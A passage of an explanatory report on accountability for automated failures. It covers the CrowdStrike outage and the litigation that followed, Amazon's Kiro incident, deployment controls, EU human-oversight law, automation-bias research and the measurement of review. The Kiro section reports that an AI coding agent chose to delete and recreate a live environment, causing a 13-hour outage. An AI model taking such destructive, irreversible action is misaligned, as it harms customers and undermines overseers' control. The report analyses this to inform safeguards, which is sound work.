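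The company updates its defences by issuing new versions of the sensor and, between versions, sending out files of detection rules. These files let the sensor recognise new kinds of attack without a change to its code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of them caused the outage of 19 July 2024.

In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a template for rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data and attackers can abuse. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. At first this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts any value, so the sensor didn't need to read a 21st.

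On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. When the sensor looked for that value, it read past the end of its list into other memory and crashed Windows. The company had several checks that might have caught the mismatch.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | All the rules had a wildcard in the 21st field |
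| Stress test in March 2024 | The test rule matched any value |
| Four rules released in March and April | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Software that validates new rules | It assumed the sensor would supply 21 values |
| Certification of the sensor through Microsoft's programme | It used the rule files that existed at the time |

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the company's decision to release the new rules to the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier rules. None of this evidence concerned a rule that used the 21st field, though the company probably thought it was enough.

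### Why every customer received it at once

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the release of detection rules, and customers could not delay them. An airline that deliberately ran an older sensor could still receive a new rule within minutes of its release.

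CrowdStrike stresses that the rule files contain configuration data and are "not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but a program in the kernel used the data to determine what to read, so a bad file could crash a machine just as bad code could. CrowdStrike had based its precautions on the type of file, but the possible damage depended on what the file could make the kernel do.

CrowdStrike describes this update as part of regular operations, intended to gather information on possible new attack techniques, and its review mentions no attack in progress that the rules had to stop. Speed is the usual reason for skipping rollout stages, and it is a good one during an attack, but delaying this update by a few hours would probably have reduced customers' protection very little.

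CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows devices. That is an average of nearly 109,000 devices for each minute the file was available.

The withdrawal protected machines that connected later, but did much less for those that had already crashed and were restarting repeatedly. Many could not stay on long enough to download a corrected file, so a technician had to delete the faulty one by hand. If half of the machines needed 15 minutes each, the repairs took more than a million hours of work. About 99% of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July.

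CrowdStrike apologised "unreservedly" in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), and its technical account is much more open than anything OpenAI or the banks published about their decisions. However, the report's six findings concern software and procedures, and they name no manager. The sixth is that each new rule should be released in stages, but the report doesn't explain who had decided that this was unnecessary or why, which an accountable owner would have had to do.

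### Delta's claim and CrowdStrike's reply

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights* mentions reports of unaccompanied children stranded at airports. The airline puts its lost revenue and extra expenses at US$550 million and its fuel savings at US$50 million, for a net loss of US$500 million. Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October, alleging breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass and four other wrongs.

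CrowdStrike disputes how much of the loss it caused. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, it and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and on the airline's refusal of offers of help. Other airlines did recover faster. Their argument is reasonable for the later days of the disruption, since Delta chose its own systems and planned its own recovery, but it does not excuse the original crash.

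The contract may matter more, because CrowdStrike's standard terms limit its liability to the fees a customer has paid. A customer who signed them could expect little more than a refund, a lawyer told Business Insider. CrowdStrike says Delta's own agreement, signed in June 2022, also limits liability and excludes "consequential damages", which are indirect losses from a breach, such as revenue from cancelled flights. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects any award to be in the "single-digit millions of dollars", which would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

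Delta therefore needs a claim outside the contract. NBC Philadelphia reported that CrowdStrike's answer relies on Georgia's economic loss rule. Under this rule, a customer whose only losses are financial generally cannot avoid a contract's terms by suing for negligence.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed part of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to continue. According to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, Delta may try to prove gross negligence, computer trespass, and a narrower claim that CrowdStrike fraudulently promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. Delta had already withdrawn its claims of product liability and unfair business practices.

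Ellerbe noted Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so this was not a finding against CrowdStrike. But CrowdStrike's own analysis supports Delta on this point. The fault appeared as soon as a sensor had to read the 21st value, and the company has since introduced a test for every new rule.

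The trespass claim depends on Delta's allegation that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its sensor software but not new rules, so the court may have to decide what Delta's choice covered. Someone at Delta may have believed that the setting kept all untested changes off the airline's computers.

The ruling was less helpful to Delta on damages. Delta's general arguments for recovering more than the contract allows did not persuade Ellerbe, and Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* takes her decision as a sign that the contract will cap any damages. According to CrowdStrike's financial report for the quarter ending in April 2026, the two sides were still in discovery, when they obtain each other's documents and testimony.

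### Whether suppliers should be able to cap their liability

There is a decent case for capping a supplier's liability. A supplier charges the same for protecting a computer in a storeroom as for one that assigns crews to aircraft, and it can't know what each failure would cost. The customer does know and can buy insurance or keep a backup system. Unlimited liability would raise prices for everyone and might leave only the largest suppliers in business. Delta was also large enough to negotiate its terms.

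The difficulty is that only the supplier controls the testing. Suppose one rule update in 10,000 contains a fault like the one in July 2024, and that releasing updates in stages would prevent the damage. Each staged release then saves Delta an average of

US$500 million / 10,000 = US$50,000

If the contract caps CrowdStrike's liability to Delta at US$10 million, the same precaution saves CrowdStrike only US$1,000 in damages to Delta. A supplier that considered only this saving would skip a precaution costing US$2,000, even if it was worth 25 times that cost to one customer. The invented bank made a similar error when it recorded a wrong block as costing £5, but the US$1,000 figure would be correct from the supplier's point of view.

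Suppliers' fear of losing customers partly makes up for the cap, though it is doubtful how far it does so in this case. CRN found that the effect on CrowdStrike's business appeared minimal, and in March 2025 the company's chief executive, George Kurtz, was already describing a "comeback story".

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, records outage-related expenses of US$60.1 million and US$117.7 million for two financial years, after insurance. A further US$18.1 million in the next quarter brought the total to about US$196 million. The company has also offered some customers settlements, which it calls immaterial and expects its insurers to cover entirely.

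### Passengers, shareholders and insurers

Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no clause capped their claims, but a federal court in Texas dismissed their proposed class action in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the court held that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even when the defendant is not an airline. An appeal court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), upheld the dismissal on 20 May without giving reasons. *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the passengers, who allege they suffered stress and physical injuries while stranded, then asked all the court's judges to reconsider.

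The Act was meant to stop each state from making its own rules for airlines. It also let the court dismiss this case without considering whether CrowdStrike had tested its update properly.

Passengers have had more success against Delta, which did not write the faulty rule but owed them a service. In May 2025 a federal judge let a proposed class action over refunds proceed, and in January 2026 a judge allowed Delta's customers to revive some of the claims they had lost (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). In June 2026 the US government closed its inquiry into the airline's disruption (iTnews, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

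CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued, claiming that the company had misled investors. A court dismissed the claim, and the judgment became final in early 2026. By April courts had also dismissed the lawsuits that shareholders brought on the company's behalf against its directors and officers. The Justice Department and the securities regulator have asked CrowdStrike for information about the outage, among other matters.

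Insurers have covered some of the losses, although they had no say in how CrowdStrike tested its rules. United Airlines says that seven of its insurers paid for losses from the outage, and it is suing an eighth, Homesite, for US$5 million (Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026)). Homesite replied that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

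### Amazon's coding agent and the deleted environment

CrowdStrike's sensors followed a rule, written by its engineers, that caused the outage, whereas Amazon's case involves an AI agent that could choose its own way to fix a problem. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, introduced a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, and customers could not use the system for 13 hours.

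Amazon published a rebuttal saying the interruption affected only one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions. Storage, databases and computing continued to work, and no customer contacted the company about the problem. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not say how long it lasted.

The Financial Times reported at least two incidents, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". They may disagree partly about what counts as affecting AWS, since Gizmodo relays that the earlier incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use.

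### A person's settings or the agent's choice

Amazon blames "user error", specifically the wrong access settings on a role, which is a set of permissions for a person or program. The company told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, and it argues in its rebuttal that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* adds that the permissions were broader than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

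TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes an unnamed source who instead emphasised to the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

These explanations are compatible, because the access settings allowed the agent to delete the environment and the agent then chose to do so. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted it, but this does not show that a person would have been as likely to. Most engineers with wide permissions would hesitate before deleting a live service to fix a fault in it, and their employers rely on that hesitation without making it a written rule. An agent with the same role may treat deletion as one more way to finish the task.

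The phrase "user error" also does not specify which user made the mistake. It could be the engineer who started Kiro, the person who set up the role, or whoever decided that an agent could work with an engineer's permissions. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had pressed its staff to use Kiro instead of rival tools. If managers encouraged engineers to delegate work to the agent and nobody checked what it could do with their access, blaming the engineer would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Amazon has not published its internal report on the cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

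Amazon says it has since added "numerous safeguards", including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. As worded, the rule covers access by either a person or an AI tool, and does not single out code or changes produced by AI. It also does not require a colleague to review every change made with that access, or require the reviewer to be senior. If a colleague approves an engineer's access and Kiro later uses it to delete something, the rule as stated might not require a second review.

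### Four controls compared

The two incidents required different precautions. Peer review would probably not have protected CrowdStrike's customers, because the new rule looked valid and the mismatch was in the sensor's code. A staged release would have done little to limit the damage at Amazon, because there was only one environment for the agent to delete.

| Control | Who becomes answerable | Delay | How it can fail |
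|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Whoever sets the stages and approves each expansion | Hours or days for the last machines | The first machines differ from the rest, or someone skips the stages |
| Limited permissions | Whoever grants the role | None for permitted actions, but other repairs must wait | The role allows more than anyone realises |
| Approval before irreversible actions | The approver, and whoever lists the actions that need approval | Minutes, or hours at night | The list omits a harmful action, or the approver misses the danger |
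| Tested reversal | Whoever maintains and rehearses it | None beforehand | It cannot reach the damaged machines, or the data is gone |

CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small first group, called a canary, and then to successively larger ones. It collects data at every stage and can withdraw the rule if something goes wrong. This works very well against faults that strike nearly every machine, and less well against rare ones. If a fault affects a share *r* of machines, the chance that a first group of *n* machines shows no sign of it is

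(1 − *r*)^*n*

If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 machines in the first group will crash. The rule would then go out to everyone and crash about 850 of 8.5 million machines. That would be a far smaller disaster than crashing all of them, unless the 850 were all the same model of hospital equipment. A varied first group is therefore more useful than a larger one of similar office laptops.

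Releasing an update in stages also leaves the last machines without the new protection for longer. During a real attack, that delay may be more dangerous than a faulty update, so a company needs someone with authority to skip the stages and a record of who did so and why. Otherwise, staff may label every update urgent.

CrowdStrike also lets customers choose where and when they receive new rules. This would have helped Delta, but it transfers part of the responsibility to customers. If an airline waits a day and is attacked in the meantime, it will have to explain the delay. An airline that accepts rules immediately can no longer say that it had no choice. This transfer is fair only if customers know enough about each update to choose sensibly, and CrowdStrike has promised release notes for this purpose.

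Limiting permissions was the simplest remedy in Amazon's case, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its role had not allowed deletion. But this makes repairs harder when one needs more access at night and the person who can grant it is asleep, so teams are tempted to grant broad permissions in advance. Giving an agent its own narrow role, with extra access that expires after an hour, avoids most of this problem. CrowdStrike has less room to restrict its sensor. CrowdStrike says Windows does not yet let a strong security product work entirely outside the kernel, though the company moves functions out as Microsoft makes that possible.

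Human approval is too slow to stop an attack that doubles every two minutes, but most defensive actions don't need it. Software can disconnect a suspicious machine at once, because someone can reconnect it later, and then wait for a person's approval before erasing anything. Deciding which actions are irreversible is harder. Kiro's plan to delete and recreate the environment sounds reversible, yet customers reportedly waited 13 hours. A better test is how long recovery would take and who would suffer in the meantime. The approver also needs to see the full action the agent proposes, because someone who approves "fix the fault in Cost Explorer" has not knowingly accepted a deletion.

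A reversal procedure is of little use unless someone has tested it under realistic conditions. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but machines had to start up and connect to benefit, and the fault prevented this. The 78-minute figure alone therefore overstates the success of the reversal. A rehearsal on one crashed computer would have shown the problem, and customers could then have planned for repairs by hand. Some systems can keep the previous rule file on the machine and return to it automatically after repeated crashes, without a connection. Somebody still has to test that the old file loads, and repeat the test as the sensor changes.

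## Human approval: what European law requires and what reviewers achieve

After the incident with its coding agent, Amazon introduced peer review for access to its live systems. European law relies on a similar safeguard for many decisions about people. Someone must consider the case before the software's recommendation takes effect, or be able to overturn the result afterwards. The law sets few requirements for how well that person must spot mistakes, and experiments suggest that reviewers miss many of them.

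### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone.

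An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose national law may authorise. An EU bank that automatically blocked a payment like the nurse's might therefore have a defence, and it could also argue that one blocked payment is not significant enough for the rule to apply.

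Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless human involvement is more than "a token review". If an employee approves every score without considering it, the decision is still solely automated in law.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. According to *Case C‑634/21* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

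Nobody could therefore give OQ a full explanation. The lender had made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, had not formally decided anything. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

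The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a bank buys from a supplier. It also weakens the defence that an employee made the final decision. If analysts block nearly every payment that the software recommends blocking, a court may well question whether they made the decisions themselves.

In February 2025 the court added that organisations must explain to the person the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must take its claim to a regulator or court and cannot just refuse to answer. Three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

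Britain, where the invented bank operates, has loosened its rule. Since February 2026 it has permitted most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The European Commission also proposed to loosen the EU's rule. A draft from the member states dropped that proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the campaign group EDRi. The member states settled their overall position on changes to the GDPR on 21 October 2026, before negotiations with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

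### Uber's fine for automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for letting software suspend drivers. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, the software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and deactivated others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions.

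Some of the suspected frauds were detours that appeared to inflate the fare. A driver might have had a good reason for a detour, such as a closed road, but the suspension stopped him earning before he could explain it.

Uber disputes much of this and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been much more common. The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, although the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

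British regulators had fined banks only for doing too little against crime, so a fine for acting too readily against suspected fraud gives compliance managers a reason to worry about false positives. The drivers will not receive the money, however, and a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation. The fine also leaves companies with the cheap and tempting option of hiring someone to approve automated decisions without examining them.

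### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them in their work. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, a provider of a "high-risk" system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

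The deployer must then choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as the European Commission's *Article 26* requires. A bank that gave an analyst excellent training but disciplined her for missing her hourly target would struggle to show that she had the necessary support.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before they were due to start in August 2026.

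| Type of high-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A company that starts using a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as the tool's design stays much the same. The 2026 regulation also softened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

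Some of the mitigations in the earlier cases would probably fall outside the Act even after 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts software that detects financial fraud, such as the system that blocked the nurse's payment. Software that reclaims public benefits is on the list, but the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, such as Robodebt's averaging rule. Article 22 does cover rule-based programs, because it applies to automated processing of any sort.

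Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, and they do not require deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much of the burden of automation bias on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause it. Their criticism is persuasive, because a warning in the software's manual will not help much if the reviewer has 400 cases to finish in a day.

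Data protection authorities have tried to clarify what the law requires. The Dutch authority's guidance of July 2025 calls for manageable workloads, suitable timing and real authority to overrule the software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists several mistaken assumptions about human review, including that automation does not influence human judgement and that people and machines always work better together.

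### How often reviewers accept a bad recommendation

Radiologists have more training than almost anyone who approves a blocked payment, and they can see the evidence for themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion, with a supposed AI system suggesting a rating for each scan. The researchers had made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main part of the experiment.

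| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right when the software's suggestion was wrong. That group included only a few radiologists, so its exact error rate is uncertain. The experiment may also understate the problem, because the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious. Someone reviewing a system that is wrong once in 200 cases has far fewer.

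*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

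The fair system led to less gender bias in the final choices, although the participants' own prejudices still affected those choices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Even careful reviewers could produce this result, because a reviewer who sees one rejected applicant usually cannot know that the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The Dutch auditors noticed how many foreign-sounding surnames appeared in the banks' reports only by counting them, and an analyst reading any one report would have seen nothing odd. An organisation that wants to catch discrimination needs someone to examine the totals across many cases.

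### Reviewers with nothing to choose

Many approval screens let people only accept or reject a recommendation. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how having fewer options affects people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one.

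The safe action was available in each of the first nine emergencies. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible for a crash than the others did. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less about it. The number of options accounted for roughly 36% of the variation in felt responsibility, estimated by dividing the study's test statistic by one less than the number of participants. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so a single real alternative was enough to preserve their sense of responsibility.

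The one-option group also made the most accurate decisions, largely because the only action available to them in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy was the right one. The result shows that people given a choice do worse than perfect software, but it cannot show how they would do with software that makes mistakes. The participants were also inexperienced and their crashes hurt nobody, whereas a professional who could lose her job might feel more responsible.

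Participants refused every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusing was a "pseudo-choice", because doing nothing could not save the drone. An analyst may also see rejection as a pseudo-choice if it means an hour of extra work and an argument with her manager.

The participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible. In an organisation, this could mean that nobody feels answerable for a failure, even though the reviewer who approved the action is on record. That reviewer could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

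### Conditions under which review helps

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time the software calculated some scores from faulty data, and neither the staff nor their managers knew. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

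The hotline staff had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. An analyst who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreement. The study compares the staff's choices with corrected scores and does not show that each choice was best for the child, but it involved real cases and errors that nobody had planted.

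In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people helped by AI usually did better than people alone. On average, however, the combination did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by just under a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A company should therefore find out whether a person or the software is better at a task before it puts a person in charge of approving the software's work.

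The order of the steps also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think for themselves, for example by deciding before they saw the AI's recommendation. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Managers who ask reviewers which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one that makes reviewers least careful.

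### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that better screens are enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government software. He argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to do what these policies ask, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer concerns about an unreliable or unfair algorithm by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the vendor and senior officials can blame that employee.

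Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises this as a move from human to "institutional" oversight.

Robodebt supports his case. The debts raised in 2015 were unlawful even though people did the averaging by hand. Someone needed to stop the whole scheme, and the employees who approved individual debts did not have that power.

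However, this would not justify removing individual review. The compliance officers whom Robodebt replaced could discover that a woman had lost her job halfway through the year. Green's own proposal keeps human oversight where an agency can show that it works. The harder objection is that a government may need months to gather evidence and hold a public review, and an agency facing a new type of fraud will want to act sooner. The agency could start with a few reversible actions and collect the evidence from those.

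### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known example of nominal review is at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described the company's PxDx software. It checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list that Cigna accepts for a given test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who signs the denial. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

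The total time is

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One doctor could do that in two and a half weeks. If each claim had received five minutes, the total would have been

300,000 × 5 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes = 25,000 hours

This is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the same two months. Anyone who knew how many claims and doctors there were could have predicted that nobody would read the files.

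An average review time can hide differences between cases. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials at once, or 0.2 seconds each. If doctors opened 5% of the claims for 20 seconds each and signed the rest in such batches, the average would be 1.19 seconds, even though no doctor had looked at 95% of the claims.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests by automatically approving claims with the right codes, and uses simple sorting technology, not AI. Cigna also pointed out that the check happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. This last point is partly fair, but a denial can leave the patient with the bill, and patients who fear another bill may skip their next test.

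If the software's code matching is simple and reliable enough to need no medical judgement, Cigna could say openly that software denies the claims and defend the list of codes. A doctor's signature suggests that someone considered whether the patient needed the test. One patient in the report, himself a doctor, fought for seven months over a US$350 vitamin D test before an outside reviewer overturned the denial. Most people would probably have paid, and Cigna's planners estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

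Patients brought a proposed class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let others go ahead, including the argument that the company's health plans promised a decision by a medical director. The ruling allowed the patients to try to prove that the doctors' review was inadequate, but did not decide whether it was.

### Time and override rates

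An organisation can test whether its reviewers assess cases before approving them, and the easiest check to start with is the time available per case. Dividing the reviewers' total working hours by the expected number of cases gives the most time they can spend on each one, on average. If reading a file properly takes four minutes and reviewers have only one, the organisation knows before launch that their approval will be a formality.

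After launch, managers should look at the full range of review times, because averages can mislead, as in the Cigna example. Very short times are good evidence that nobody read the file. Long times prove little, because a reviewer may open a case and then answer her email, or wait 30 seconds before clicking if she learns that managers check for fast decisions.

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose two teams each handle 10,000 recommendations. The first team's software is wrong in 2% of cases, and its attentive reviewers catch 90% of those errors. The second team's software is wrong in 20% of cases, and its inattentive reviewers catch 10% of those errors. Reviewers in both teams also reject 1% of the correct recommendations.

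| | Good software, attentive team | Poor software, inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 200 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 98 | 80 |
| Override rate | 2.78% | 2.80% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 65% | 71% |
| Errors approved | 20 | 1,800 |

The override rates are almost identical, although the second team approves 90 times as many errors. Checking whether the overrides were justified is even more misleading, because the inattentive team scores better. The difference appears only in the approvals, which managers have the least reason to review because nobody has objected to them.

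A target for overrides would be a mistake. Reviewers who have to reject 5% of recommendations will find 5% to reject, and they may choose cases where the customer is unlikely to complain. Tracking changes in the override rate is more useful. If overrides halve after a software update, either the recommendations have improved or the reviewers have begun to trust the software too much, and a manager can investigate which.

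### Planted errors and independent re-review

An organisation can measure reviewers' attention directly by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong in their queue and counting how many they catch. Airports test X-ray screeners this way by adding fictional weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A bank could use old cases whose true outcome it knows, but must make sure that an approved test case never leads to a real block.

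Small tests give imprecise estimates of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. A manager who plants two errors a week for one reviewer would need almost two years to reach 200, so judging the team or the design of the screen is usually more sensible than ranking individuals.

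The test can also overstate how well reviewers detect errors, because an error that a manager invents may be more obvious than the ones the software makes. The measured detection rate will also be too high if planted errors are common, because reviewers become more alert than they would be in ordinary work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools among other objects on a screen missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

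Independent re-review finds errors the software actually makes. A second person judges a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include approvals. In the example above, re-reviewing 500 approved cases would find about one error from the first team and 93 from the second, assuming the person re-reviewing recognises them all.

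High agreement between two reviewers is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each of them approved 97% of cases at random without reading anything, they would still agree 94% of the time:

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94

Two careful reviewers may also miss the same thing, especially when they read the same incomplete file. Someone re-reviewing the plumber's case from his bank records alone would probably repeat the analyst's mistake, because the records don't include the undertaker's invoice. In some of the sampled cases, the second reviewer should be able to contact the customer or look for other evidence. This is expensive, and in a financial-crime case the ban on tipping off limits what she can ask.

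### Decision records

A usable record lets an outsider reconstruct what the reviewer knew and did. It should contain the recommendation, the software version, the information on the reviewer's screen, the time she spent, her decision and her reason for it. If someone senior overruled her, the record should name that person and preserve her original view.

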